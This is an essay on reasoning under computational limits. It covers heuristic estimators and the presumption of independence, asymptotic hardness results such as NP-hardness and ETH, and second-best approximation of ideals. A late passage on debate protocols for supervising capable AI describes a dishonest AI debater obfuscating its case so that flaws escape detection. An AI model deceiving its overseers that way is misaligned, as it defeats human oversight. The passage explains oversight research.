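Hacking's and Gaifman's rules restrict which probabilities a reasoner can hold together but don't supply any. The 0.3 for "both" came from multiplying 0.6 by 0.5, which is correct if A and B are independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts by presuming independence by default. The paper was written at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that hopes to apply such reasoning to neural networks, where its researchers expect formal proof to be impossible.

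They want to build what they call a heuristic estimator. This is an efficient program that takes a mathematically defined quantity X and a finite set of arguments, π₁ to πₙ, and returns a best guess:

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

A heuristic estimator always gives a number and revises it when given another argument, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The estimator treats two parts of a problem as independent unless one of the arguments connects them.

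The presumption of independence gives an answer to an old question about pi. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes Kurt Gödel's remark that mathematicians can already estimate the probability of some general claims. Gödel's example was that for every n there is a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th digits of pi, which he thought became more probable as one checked more cases. George Boolos asked how far one would have to check before the probability exceeded 0.999. The calculation starts at n = 2 and assumes that the digits are independent and that each has a one in ten chance of being 0. Only one digit lies between the second and the fourth, so the claim fails at n = 2 with probability 1/10. Five digits lie between the third and the ninth, and they are all 0 with probability 1/100,000. For n = 4 there are eleven digits, so failure is far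 less likely still. After checking only n = 2, one can therefore give the claim a probability of about 0.99999.

Christiano and colleagues' main example is the number of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to know how many pairs there are below a million. By the prime number theorem, a random number between 1 and N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, which is 1/13.8 when N is a million. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the number of pairs is about

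N / (ln N)² = 1,000,000 / 190.9 ≈ 5,240.

Then somebody points out that if x is odd, so is x + 2. The chance that neither is divisible by 2 is therefore 1/2, not the 1/4 that independence implies, which doubles the estimate. For divisibility by 3, the true chance is 1/3 rather than 4/9, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16 and the factor for 7 is 35/36. The factors for all the primes multiply to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to about 6,920. Small numbers are also prime more often than numbers near a million, and using 1/ln x for each x, instead of 1/ln N for all of them, raises the estimate to about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

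The estimate grows without limit as N grows. Applying the presumption again, this time to treat the pairs as independent, gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

### When the presumption is wrong

The same reasoning predicts about 5,240 pairs of primes below a million that differ by one, and infinitely many in all. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The correction for divisibility by 2, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, reduces this estimate to zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore warn that the estimator's probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, and not the possibility that someone will find a new connection, which a bettor also has to allow for.

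Estimates can rise and fall as one considers more arguments. Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n = 4, but the presumption initially gives a 2.8 per cent chance that one exists. Checking a few small cases lowers this to 2.3 per cent, and taking into account that any solution can be multiplied by a constant to get another lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Looking at how fourth powers are spread out then raises it to 1.7 per cent, and looking at their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2 per cent.

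For n = 3, the estimator initially assigns probability 1 to the existence of solutions. The expected number is about one for a and b up to 100, and about three for a and b up to a million, but there are none. An algebraic formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so the cases are far from independent. But the presumption correctly contradicts Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. It implies that they do so infinitely often but very rarely, and Noam Elkies found a case in 1988.

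Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. This is evidence that the method applies widely, but it doesn't show how often the conclusions are true.

### Conditions that are hard to meet together

Christiano and colleagues list six conditions for a good estimator, all of which apply at any stage:

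- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If an argument contains a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimate is not negative.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It multiplies its estimates of two quantities when no argument gives a reason to think they are related.

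In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six. An estimator that always guesses the midpoint of the proved lower and upper bounds respects proofs but fails the condition on sums. For two yes-or-no facts about which nobody can prove anything, it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination holds.

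*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes an efficient estimator for logical circuits that meets the conditions on sums and proofs. The estimator lists the constraints these conditions place on its estimates and finds numbers that satisfy them all. However, it fails another condition because uninformative arguments change its estimates.

No reasonable estimator can get closer to the truth with every valid argument it receives. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises it to 90.5. The true sum is 78, so this correct proof makes the estimate worse. A dishonest adviser could do more damage by supplying proofs of only the nine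 digits that are 5 or higher, which would raise the estimate to 109.5. A rule for responding to arguments therefore protects a reasoner only as far as she can trust how they were chosen.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose instead that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If its estimate is 90 before it receives the proof about √101, its best guess at its next estimate should also be 90. If it expected 90.5, it should already have changed its estimate to 90.5. But a program could meet this condition by recognising questions about its future estimates and answering with its present one. The researchers therefore tried another condition, which they call accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a range of problems and to be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates it combines.

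Accuracy was hard to combine with the condition on proofs. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that can be made by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. It is very hard to compute for large tables, but there are three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. A weighted sum of the three is accurate for tables of random positive and negative numbers. But for a 3-by-3 table with a 10 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, it gives about −2.5, although a table without negative numbers cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the grand-total estimate gives the correct answer for this table, 0, and never gives a negative number for a table that has none. But this method isn't accurate across the range of random tables.

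Christiano and colleagues suspect that a program could satisfy both conditions artificially, by ignoring all three estimates whenever a table had no negative numbers. For the related problem of estimating the average product of many correlated quantities, they prove that finding the accurate weighted sum of two simple estimates is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. They conjecture that every other accurate estimator is also infeasible to compute. They gave up on accuracy, partly because the choice of range seemed arbitrary, and in 2024 they had no replacement that satisfied them.

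### Good on average, for large enough problems

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel accept a range of problems as given, and ask what the best possible average performance on it would be. In their theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators, which they published in 2016, the problems of each size n come with a probability distribution, and f is the true answer, such as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A program P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

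average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(n),

where ε(n) is an allowance that shrinks to zero as n grows.

This can rule out beliefs that Hacking's rule permits. Suppose that a fixed share of the problems of every size come in pairs like A and B, that a quick program can recognise the pairs, and that P always gives the two claims probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A rival that lowers each probability by 0.05 has a smaller total squared error in every case: 0.405 instead of 0.41 if A is true, 0.605 instead of 0.61 if B is true, and 0.505 instead of 0.61 if neither is. The rival's advantage doesn't shrink as the problems grow, so P is not optimal, even if nobody has ever noticed that the claims exclude each other. But P can still be optimal if it makes this mistake only on problems up to size one million, because optimality is also a guarantee about a limit, in this case as problem size grows.

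MacFie explains why such theories deal with whole classes of problems. For a single question, as for the bettor's single ticket, the best program just prints the right answer. Judging programs by their worst case doesn't help either. By that standard, a program that can't solve the problem exactly can do no better than always answer 0.5, because any firmer answer might be wrong. Programs therefore have to be judged by their average performance. MacFie adds that anyone who measures computation asymptotically must also measure the quality of beliefs asymptotically, so that no finite set of questions can make a difference.

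One could also avoid asymptotics by fixing the machine, the time limit and the problem size, and looking for the program with the lowest average error. This is bounded optimality applied to beliefs, and it has the same drawbacks.

### Unnoticed implications

Hacking's rule permits much less reasonable beliefs than 0.6 and 0.5. If a bettor has never noticed that a digit can have only one value, the rule lets her pay 90 cents for a ticket on each of the ten possibilities, so she spends $9 and is certain to get back $1. The rule requires less of a bettor who has thought less. Gaifman's rule has the same weakness if she can choose a small set of sentences. If she is a logical inductor, she must eventually stop making such mistakes, but possibly not before her last bet.

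A defender of Hacking can say that her beliefs fit together as well as her thinking allows, and that her mistake was to stop thinking too soon. Adding up ten prices takes a few seconds and would save her $8, so she should have done it, by the rule that compares the value of a computation with the time and effort it takes. By the same rule, she didn't need to compute the quadrillionth digit of pi. Together, the two rules exclude the silly beliefs and allow the reasonable ones without referring to a limit.

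This defence partly works, but it leads back to the regress. The implications she notices depend on a habit she hasn't checked, which may be a bad one. Judging the habit means looking at how it performs over many problems, as Kosoy and Appel do, although for her purposes the problems should be of the sizes she meets.

A person with a finite budget can obey Hacking's rule all her life, and her beliefs could still be the beginning of a logical inductor, because finitely many changes to a sequence of prices never affect whether it is one. The limit criterion therefore gives her no reason to break the rule, but it also doesn't help her follow it.

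The presumption of independence is more useful to her because it supplies numbers, but nobody has proved that it is reliable. According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical inductor would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture just because someone showed it their argument. It would rely on such arguments only after they had predicted well. They see themselves in much the same position, trying to formalise a kind of reasoning that often seems to work. The case for relying on the presumption today is therefore its record, which includes an estimate of twin primes that was 1 per cent too high and complete confidence that solutions exist for cubes, when none do.

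## Whether proofs of hardness apply to a reasoner of fixed size

People fall back on rules like the presumption of independence because the exact calculation takes too long. To show that this is unavoidable, they often cite the theorem that exact probabilistic inference is NP-hard. But NP-hardness is itself an asymptotic property, since it concerns how the work grows as problems get larger. Anyone who thinks limit results have no bearing on a finite reasoner therefore has to ask whether they can rely on this theorem.

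### What the theorem proves

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A standard problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", the task is to find values that make it true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

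Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. (A Bayesian network is a set of probabilities together with a diagram of which facts depend directly on which.) The idea behind such proofs is simple. Take a SAT formula with n variables and let n fair coins set their values. The probability that the formula comes out true is

number of solutions / 2ⁿ.

This probability is above zero only if the formula has a solution. A reasoner that could compute exact probabilities quickly could therefore also solve SAT quickly.

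The proof shows only that inference is at least as hard as SAT. Concluding that no fast method exists requires assuming that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called whether P equals NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Eight days earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off.

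Proving either that P = NP or that P ≠ NP could leave practice unchanged. As Fortnow points out, P might equal NP because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to run. If P ≠ NP, programs might still work well on every problem people care about.

The argument about finite changes also applies here. If a program stores the answer to every case of an NP-hard problem up to some size N, it can answer those cases immediately, but the problem is still NP-hard. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that working out who wins from a given chess position on an n-by-n board takes exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. Their proof doesn't apply to the ordinary 8-by-8 board, which has a finite number of positions that a large enough table could cover. Nobody plays perfect chess, because that table would be far too large, but this follows from the number of positions on the 8-by-8 board and not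 from the proof.

A critic of limit results can't consistently give NP-hardness, on its own, as her reason for using heuristics. She can still say that the doctor's full table for 100 facts would take trillions of years to read, but that claim is about one size and one method, and it doesn't rule out a better method. Defenders of bounded optimality have themselves relied on complexity theory. Russell and Subramanian, for example, doubted that AI researchers would have set out to build calculatively rational programs if they had known the intractability results at the start.

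### Where one method overtakes another

Suppose one method takes 1,000 n log₂ n steps on a problem of size n and another takes n². The first method's step count grows more slowly, but it is faster only when n is above about 13,700. At n = 1,000 it takes ten times as long as the second, and at n = 1,000,000 it takes a fiftieth of the time.

Some well-known methods become faster than the alternatives only on problems larger than any that people meet. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method whose running time grows as n^2.81, and programmers sometimes use it on large matrices. Later researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37, but nobody uses their methods because the constants are so large. In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, one of several hundred results that the company released together.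 Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, knew of no direct practical implications of any of these results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

An improvement can be tiny even without a large constant factor. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. Theorists long conjectured that the n² method was essentially the best possible, until an Anthropic model found one that takes n^1.9992 steps, up to a constant factor. If the two methods had equal constants, the new one would save less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers.

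A worst-case result can also make a method look slower than it usually is in practice. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, solves problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. It moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions, improving the result each time. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems with n variables in which it visits all 2ⁿ corners. At a million corners a second, such a problem with 50 variables would take 36 years. On the problems businesses have, the number of moves is usually only a few times the number of requirements. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, from 1979, is guaranteed to run in polynomial time in every case, but it is much slower in practice.

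Spielman and Teng explained part of the difference in 2004 by proving that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average when a little random noise is added to the numbers in any linear program. The bad cases are therefore rare, and small changes to their numbers usually remove the difficulty, so a problem made of rough measurements is unlikely to be one of them. The theorem still describes how running time grows with problem size, but it concerns cases much more like the ones people meet.

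### A hardness assumption that failed

The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, holds that any method for 3-SAT, in which each clause of the formula has three variables, must take at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers have used it to estimate precisely how hard many other problems are. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

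Ten years later, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis within days of each other. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm without human input. The algorithm even counts the solutions, which is the number one needs for the exact probability in the coin-tossing example. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's version grows as

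n × log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below cn for every c.

Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates how large a formula has to be before OpenAI's method does more than try every combination. For the faster of the method's two versions, the threshold is 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat the methods that practical SAT programs already use.

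Every hardness result that assumed the hypothesis lost its support, but no practical SAT program became faster. Computational Complexity adds that the results may still be true. A reasoner who had cited the hypothesis as her reason for avoiding exact inference had a poor reason, although she was probably right to avoid it.

### Minds that can only do tractable things

Psychologists have used hardness results to decide which theories of the mind to take seriously. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, Iris van Rooij (2008) argued that people can only have mental abilities that require realistic amounts of time and memory. A theory is wrong or incomplete if it implies that people solve an intractable problem whenever they recognise a face or explain a friend's behaviour.

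Researchers had often taken "realistic" to mean polynomial time. This is a poor test at any particular size. A method that takes n¹⁰ steps passes it but needs 10²⁰ steps for 100 inputs, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps fails it but is quick on small problems. Van Rooij proposed a looser condition, fixed-parameter tractability, which allows a running time of

f(k) × nᶜ,

where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant, and k is some feature of the problem other than its size. The function f may grow as fast as it likes, so the method is practical only while k is small.

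For exact inference, one such feature is the network's treewidth, which is roughly the number of facts a reasoner has to keep track of at once as she works through the diagram. If each of the doctor's facts depends directly only on the one before, the treewidth is 1. For n yes-or-no facts and treewidth w, exact inference takes about n × 2^(w+1) steps. With 100 facts, that is 1,600 steps for a treewidth of 3 and about 200 billion for a treewidth of 30.

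This makes a theory easier to test. Someone who thinks that people reason exactly about 100 facts must also assume that the treewidth is small in everyday life, and can then check whether people start to fail as the facts become more entangled. The numbers 1,600 and 200 billion are enough to show that this assumption is needed, without any theorem about large n. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag went further in 2010 and proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no general method can be efficient on networks of large treewidth.

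### Whether approximation is a way out

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* that the hardness of computing probabilities matters even if the mind doesn't compute them exactly. Dagum and Luby had proved in 1993 that even approximate inference is NP-hard.

Take a SAT formula again, with fair coins setting its variables, and toss one extra coin. Suppose the reasoner learns that one of two things happened: either the extra coin was heads and the formula came out true, or the extra coin was tails and all the other coins were heads. She wants the probability that the extra coin was heads. If the formula has s solutions, there are s equally likely ways for it to be heads and one way for it to be tails, so the probability is

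s / (s + 1).

This is 0 if the formula has no solutions and at least 1/2 if it has one or more. An estimate that is off by less than 1/4 is therefore enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.

Sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty. If there are 100 variables and one solution, a reasoner who imagines sets of coin tosses at random and keeps only those that fit what she has learned will keep about one in 10³⁰. In the earlier example, a reasoner who lost 0.1 units for each sample did best by taking just one. Here a single sample from the right distribution would reveal a solution at least half the time if there were any, so drawing it is about as hard as solving the puzzle. Models in which people base decisions on a few samples therefore leave out part of the work unless they explain how people get the samples so easily.

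Approximation does help with some hard problems, such as computing the permanent of a table, the sum of products that caused trouble for heuristic estimators. In 2004, Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published a randomised polynomial-time method that approximates the permanent as closely as one likes, provided that no number in the table is negative. Saying that the mind approximates is therefore the start of an explanation, which still has to show that the approximation in question is feasible.

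### Structure in real problems

Real problems are seldom the hardest of their size, and SAT is the best example. Modern SAT programs use clause learning. The program guesses values until it meets a contradiction, works out which guesses caused it, and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Engineers check chip and software designs by running these programs on formulas with millions of variables. The same programs can fail on random formulas with only a few hundred variables if the number of clauses is about 4.3 times the number of variables.

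Size is therefore a bad guide to difficulty here, and so is any theorem stated only in terms of size. Engineers know from experience that their formulas are easy, but researchers don't agree on why. So van Rooij can reply that psychologists who say everyday problems have helpful structure have not yet given an explanation, and that fixed-parameter analysis requires them to name the structure. This seems right as advice to psychologists, but it gives no reason to think that a person or program that already copes well with its problems must be failing somehow.

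A recent dispute depended on the same point. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that nobody can feasibly build a system with human-like cognition by training it on data. They imagined an engineer working in ideal conditions, who could draw as many examples as she liked of how people behave in different situations. She had to find a program, no longer than some limit, whose behavior matched what a person might do noticeably more often than chance. They argued that a fast method for this would also solve a known NP-hard problem, that of distinguishing data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance. They concluded that the engineer's task was intractable too, given a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

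Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. The proof requires the engineer's method to work for any kind of data, including data built to conceal the answer to a hard puzzle. Human behaviour is one particular kind, and nobody has shown that it conceals such answers. Guerzhoy saw two obstacles to repairing the proof: it would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that any given learning system finds some patterns more easily than others.

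The objection shows that the proof fails, but not that its conclusion is false. AI models that have learned from data to prove famous theorems don't show that either, since van Rooij and her colleagues were concerned with matching human thought in general rather than surpassing it at some tasks. But even a repaired proof would show only how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, not that it is too much for situations as complex as those people face.

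### Proofs that need no assumption

In November 2026 theorists finally obtained a major hardness result that doesn't rest on a conjecture. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. They show that no circuit made only of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n table with a number of operations that is polynomial in n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as

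2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above zero.

This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but n may have to be very large first. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the bound passes n² at n = 256, n³ at about 134 million and n¹⁰ at 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If c is 0.1, it doesn't pass n² until n reaches 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. With c equal to 1, the bound for a 100-by-100 table is fewer than 6,000 operations, although the table has 10,000 entries. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations. A laptop can handle a 30-by-30 table that way, but no computer could handle a 100-by-100 one. Someone who needs the permanent of a 100-by-100 table learns nothing from the theorem about whether a quick method exists for it.

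The theorem also doesn't settle P versus NP. An ordinary computer can inspect the individual digits of a number, which an algebraic circuit can't. Computational Complexity also points out that some questions are much easier for algebraic circuits than for logical ones. Deciding whether any input makes a logical circuit output "true" is NP-complete, even for some very simple circuits, but trying random numbers is a quick way to test whether an algebraic circuit ever outputs anything but zero.

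A day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI released a lower bound without a hidden constant. It proved that an arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least

n^2.25 / 2

multiplications or divisions. One can put in any n. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the minimum is about 2.8 million, against a billion for the ordinary method. The bound is a real constraint at that size, though a loose one, and it leaves plenty of room for faster methods.

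Some hardness proofs give strong bounds for inputs of a fixed size. In work that began with Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, Stockmeyer and Meyer studied a simple logical language about finite sets of whole numbers. They proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to correctly tell whether each sentence of up to 610 symbols is true or false. A computer that runs for a limited time is equivalent to a circuit, and multiplying its bits of memory by its number of steps gives roughly the number of gates. For the bettor's laptop running for ten seconds, that is perhaps 10²¹. Any reasoner that fits in the universe must therefore get some of these sentences wrong or leave them unanswered. The proof involves no limit and no assumption about P and NP, so even the strictest critic of limit results can use it.

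A simple count gives a similar result for judgements in general. There are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of n facts, and each program can produce only one of them. For 40 facts, nearly all of these assignments need a program almost 2⁴⁰ bits long, or about 137 gigabytes, so a machine with less memory can't hold a program for most of them. But the count doesn't identify any particular judgement as hard, and the ones people care about may be among the few that have short programs. Similarly, Stockmeyer and Meyer's proof doesn't show which of the sentences are hard.

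### Systems that keep growing

Growth rates matter more to someone whose problems and machines will keep getting larger. With a budget of 10 billion steps, the earlier method that takes n² steps can handle a problem of size 100,000, and the one that takes 1,000 n log₂ n steps can handle one of about 530,000. With a thousand times the budget, these sizes rise to 3.2 million and about 350 million. A designer who expects such growth should prefer the second method even if it is ten times slower on her current problems of size 1,000, because it will be faster once their size has doubled four times.

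She still needs a rough idea of where the crossing point is, because growth makes an asymptotic comparison relevant only if the system can grow past the point where the comparison begins to hold. Getting from a million variables to the size at which OpenAI's 3-SAT method stops being an exhaustive search would take about 131,000 doublings, and no computer will ever have the memory for a problem that large.

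Some researchers use growth rates to design ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge who couldn't check it alone. Early versions of the theory assumed that the honest debater could carry out exponentially long computations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent that does exponentially more. In one of them, defending a computation of T steps takes on the order of T log T steps. But a dishonest debater could still, with little computation, break its case into parts whose flaw was too hard for the honest one to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers,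 gives a protocol in which the honest debater needs about as much computation as its opponent, provided the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in judging the parts. If T is a trillion, T log₂ T is about 40 trillion, so an honest debater that could run 10¹⁶ steps would have enough even if the constant factor omitted from the growth rate were as large as 250. No computer could run 2ᵀ steps. The proofs therefore rule out one way for debate to fail as AI systems grow, but engineers would have to measure the constants to learn how much computation debate takes with any particular model.

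## Whether coming closer to the ideal makes a limited reasoner better

Nobody can search chess to the end or run a logical inductor for long, so defenders of such procedures, including Garrabrant and colleagues, usually recommend them as ideals to approximate. This assumes that a method improves as it comes closer to the ideal. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, calls this assumption the Approximation Thesis and gives mathematical reasons to doubt it. Researchers have also tested it on game-playing programs, simple prediction rules and language models, with mixed results.

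### The theory of the second best

"Coming closer" can mean moving to a position nearer the ideal or getting nearly as much of what one wants, and these can conflict. Daoust illustrates this with a curve with two peaks. Suppose a walker is on the side of a low hill, and a valley separates her from a higher one. If she has no time to cross the valley, every step towards the higher summit takes her further down, so she should climb the low hill instead.

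Copying the features of an ideal situation can also go wrong. Daoust's ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, but if nobody comes, the host should not bake for 100. She does better to preserve a relationship, such as one slice per guest, which means baking nothing. But preserving relationships is not always safe either, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956. In their theory of the second best, if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy.

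Daoust gives an example with a apples, b bananas and c cherries. The consumer's welfare is ab + bc + ca, and her choice has to satisfy

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

Her best choice is about 0.58 apples and 0.67 each of bananas and cherries, for a welfare of 1.218. One condition for this optimum is that she has equal amounts of bananas and cherries. A second concerns the balance between apples and cherries, and Daoust adds a restriction that makes this second condition impossible to meet. Her best choice under the restriction is about 0.33 apples, 0.63 bananas and 0.95 cherries, for a welfare of 1.108. If she still keeps bananas and cherries equal, she gets 1.097, which is 1 per cent less. The loss can be much larger in other examples.

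The theorem applies when someone is maximising a quantity under a constraint, at least three things can vary continuously, and they interact, so that the best amount of one depends on the others. For instance, petrol is useless without a car. When things don't interact and one condition can't be met, the remaining conditions are still worth meeting. Daoust points out that several philosophers who appeal to the theory describe ideals as lists of features, which doesn't fit the mathematics.

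The parts of ideal reasoning often interact. An ideal reasoner uses all her evidence and calculates instantly, but a slow reasoner who tries to use all her evidence may miss every deadline. Anyone who recommends an ideal to a slow reasoner has to show that her way of approaching it avoids this sort of harm.

### Repairing incoherent beliefs

Philosophers have studied this question most fully for coherence. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a certain large number is prime and 0.4 to the claim that it isn't. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so she is incoherent. We can measure her inaccuracy by squaring the gap between each probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the results. She could become coherent by lowering 0.8 to 0.6, or by lowering both probabilities by 0.1.

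| Probability of prime, not prime | Inaccuracy if prime | Inaccuracy if not prime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

If the number is prime, changing 0.8 to 0.6 removes her incoherence but makes her beliefs less accurate. Lowering both probabilities by 0.1 instead makes her beliefs more accurate whether or not the number is prime.

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Her argument relies on a theorem she proved with Glauber De Bona. If an incoherent reasoner moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent probabilities, her beliefs become more accurate however things turn out, even if she stops on the way. The theorem requires a measure of inaccuracy that is a sum over a finite set of claims, is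 continuous and convex, and gives people no incentive to misstate their probabilities. The measure of distance has to match it. Squared error meets these conditions, and its matching measure is the square of the ordinary distance. In the example, the nearest coherent probabilities to 0.8 and 0.4 are 0.7 and 0.3. The squared distance between the two pairs is 0.02, and moving to the coherent pair reduces the reasoner's inaccuracy by the same amount in either case.

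With squared error, she can also repair one conflict at a time and leave the others. Each law of probability confines her beliefs to a region without dents or holes that includes every way the truth could turn out. Moving to the nearest point of such a region brings her closer to everything in it. A reasoner who follows Hacking's rule and repairs only the conflicts she has noticed is therefore sure to gain accuracy if she moves to the nearest point each time. This answers the second-best objection without requiring her ever to reach full coherence.

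However, this answer applies only to particular routes towards coherence, and being closer to coherence does not always make probabilities more accurate. For example, probabilities of 0.6 that a number is prime and 0.4 that it is not are coherent, but if the number is prime, they are less accurate than the incoherent probabilities 0.8 and 0.4.

The shortest route to coherence can also be a bad one for someone who has other relevant knowledge. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek describes Joshua, who knows that a coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time but gives heads and tails a probability of 0.2 each. A bookmaker could buy a dollar ticket on each side from him for 20 cents and be sure of making 60 cents. Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, protects Joshua from the bookmaker and cuts his squared error from 0.68 to 0.50, whichever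 way the coin lands, but it moves his probability for heads away from the 20 per cent he knows to be correct.

Suppose Joshua has to choose between two bets. The cautious bet pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the bold one loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the real chances, the bold bet is worth 4.6 on average and the cautious one 3.8. If Joshua decides by his probability for heads, he makes the right choice at 0.2 but switches to the cautious bet once that probability passes 1/3. If he decides by his probability for tails, he chooses the cautious bet all the way to 0.5, because he would switch to the bold one only above 2/3. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 can therefore make his choice worse but not better. He should move to 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails instead, because his squared error would then average only 0.32, even though it would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads.

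Konek concludes that being hard to exploit is a poor measure of how well beliefs guide action, and proposes measuring guidance much as we measure accuracy. If the two measures are similar enough, at least one way of becoming more coherent is certain to improve both. But a limited reasoner still has to decide whether trying is worthwhile, since finding the nearest coherent probabilities for many claims at once may take more computation than she has. Konek notes that Staffel declines to give general advice on how to improve coherence, partly because a person may have better uses for the mental effort.

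### When looking further ahead gives worse moves

A chess program would play perfectly if it could search every line to the end of the game. Since it can't, it looks a certain number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move. This method is called minimax. Programmers had long assumed that looking further ahead improves the result.

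Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in infinitely many games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions worse unless the search reaches the end of the game. According to Zuckerman et al., Don Beal discovered this independently.

In the simplest of Nau's games, every position offers two moves, and whenever the choice matters, one is right and the other wrong. Suppose a program judges each position to be won or lost, is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and tosses a coin if both moves look equally good. When it looks one move ahead, it chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. When it looks two moves ahead, a winning move looks good only if the program correctly judges both of the opponent's replies, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time. It gives the losing move a good verdict 9 per cent of the time, so its choice is now right only 86 per cent of the time. Looking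 further multiplies the opportunities for error:

| Moves ahead | Right choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 59% |
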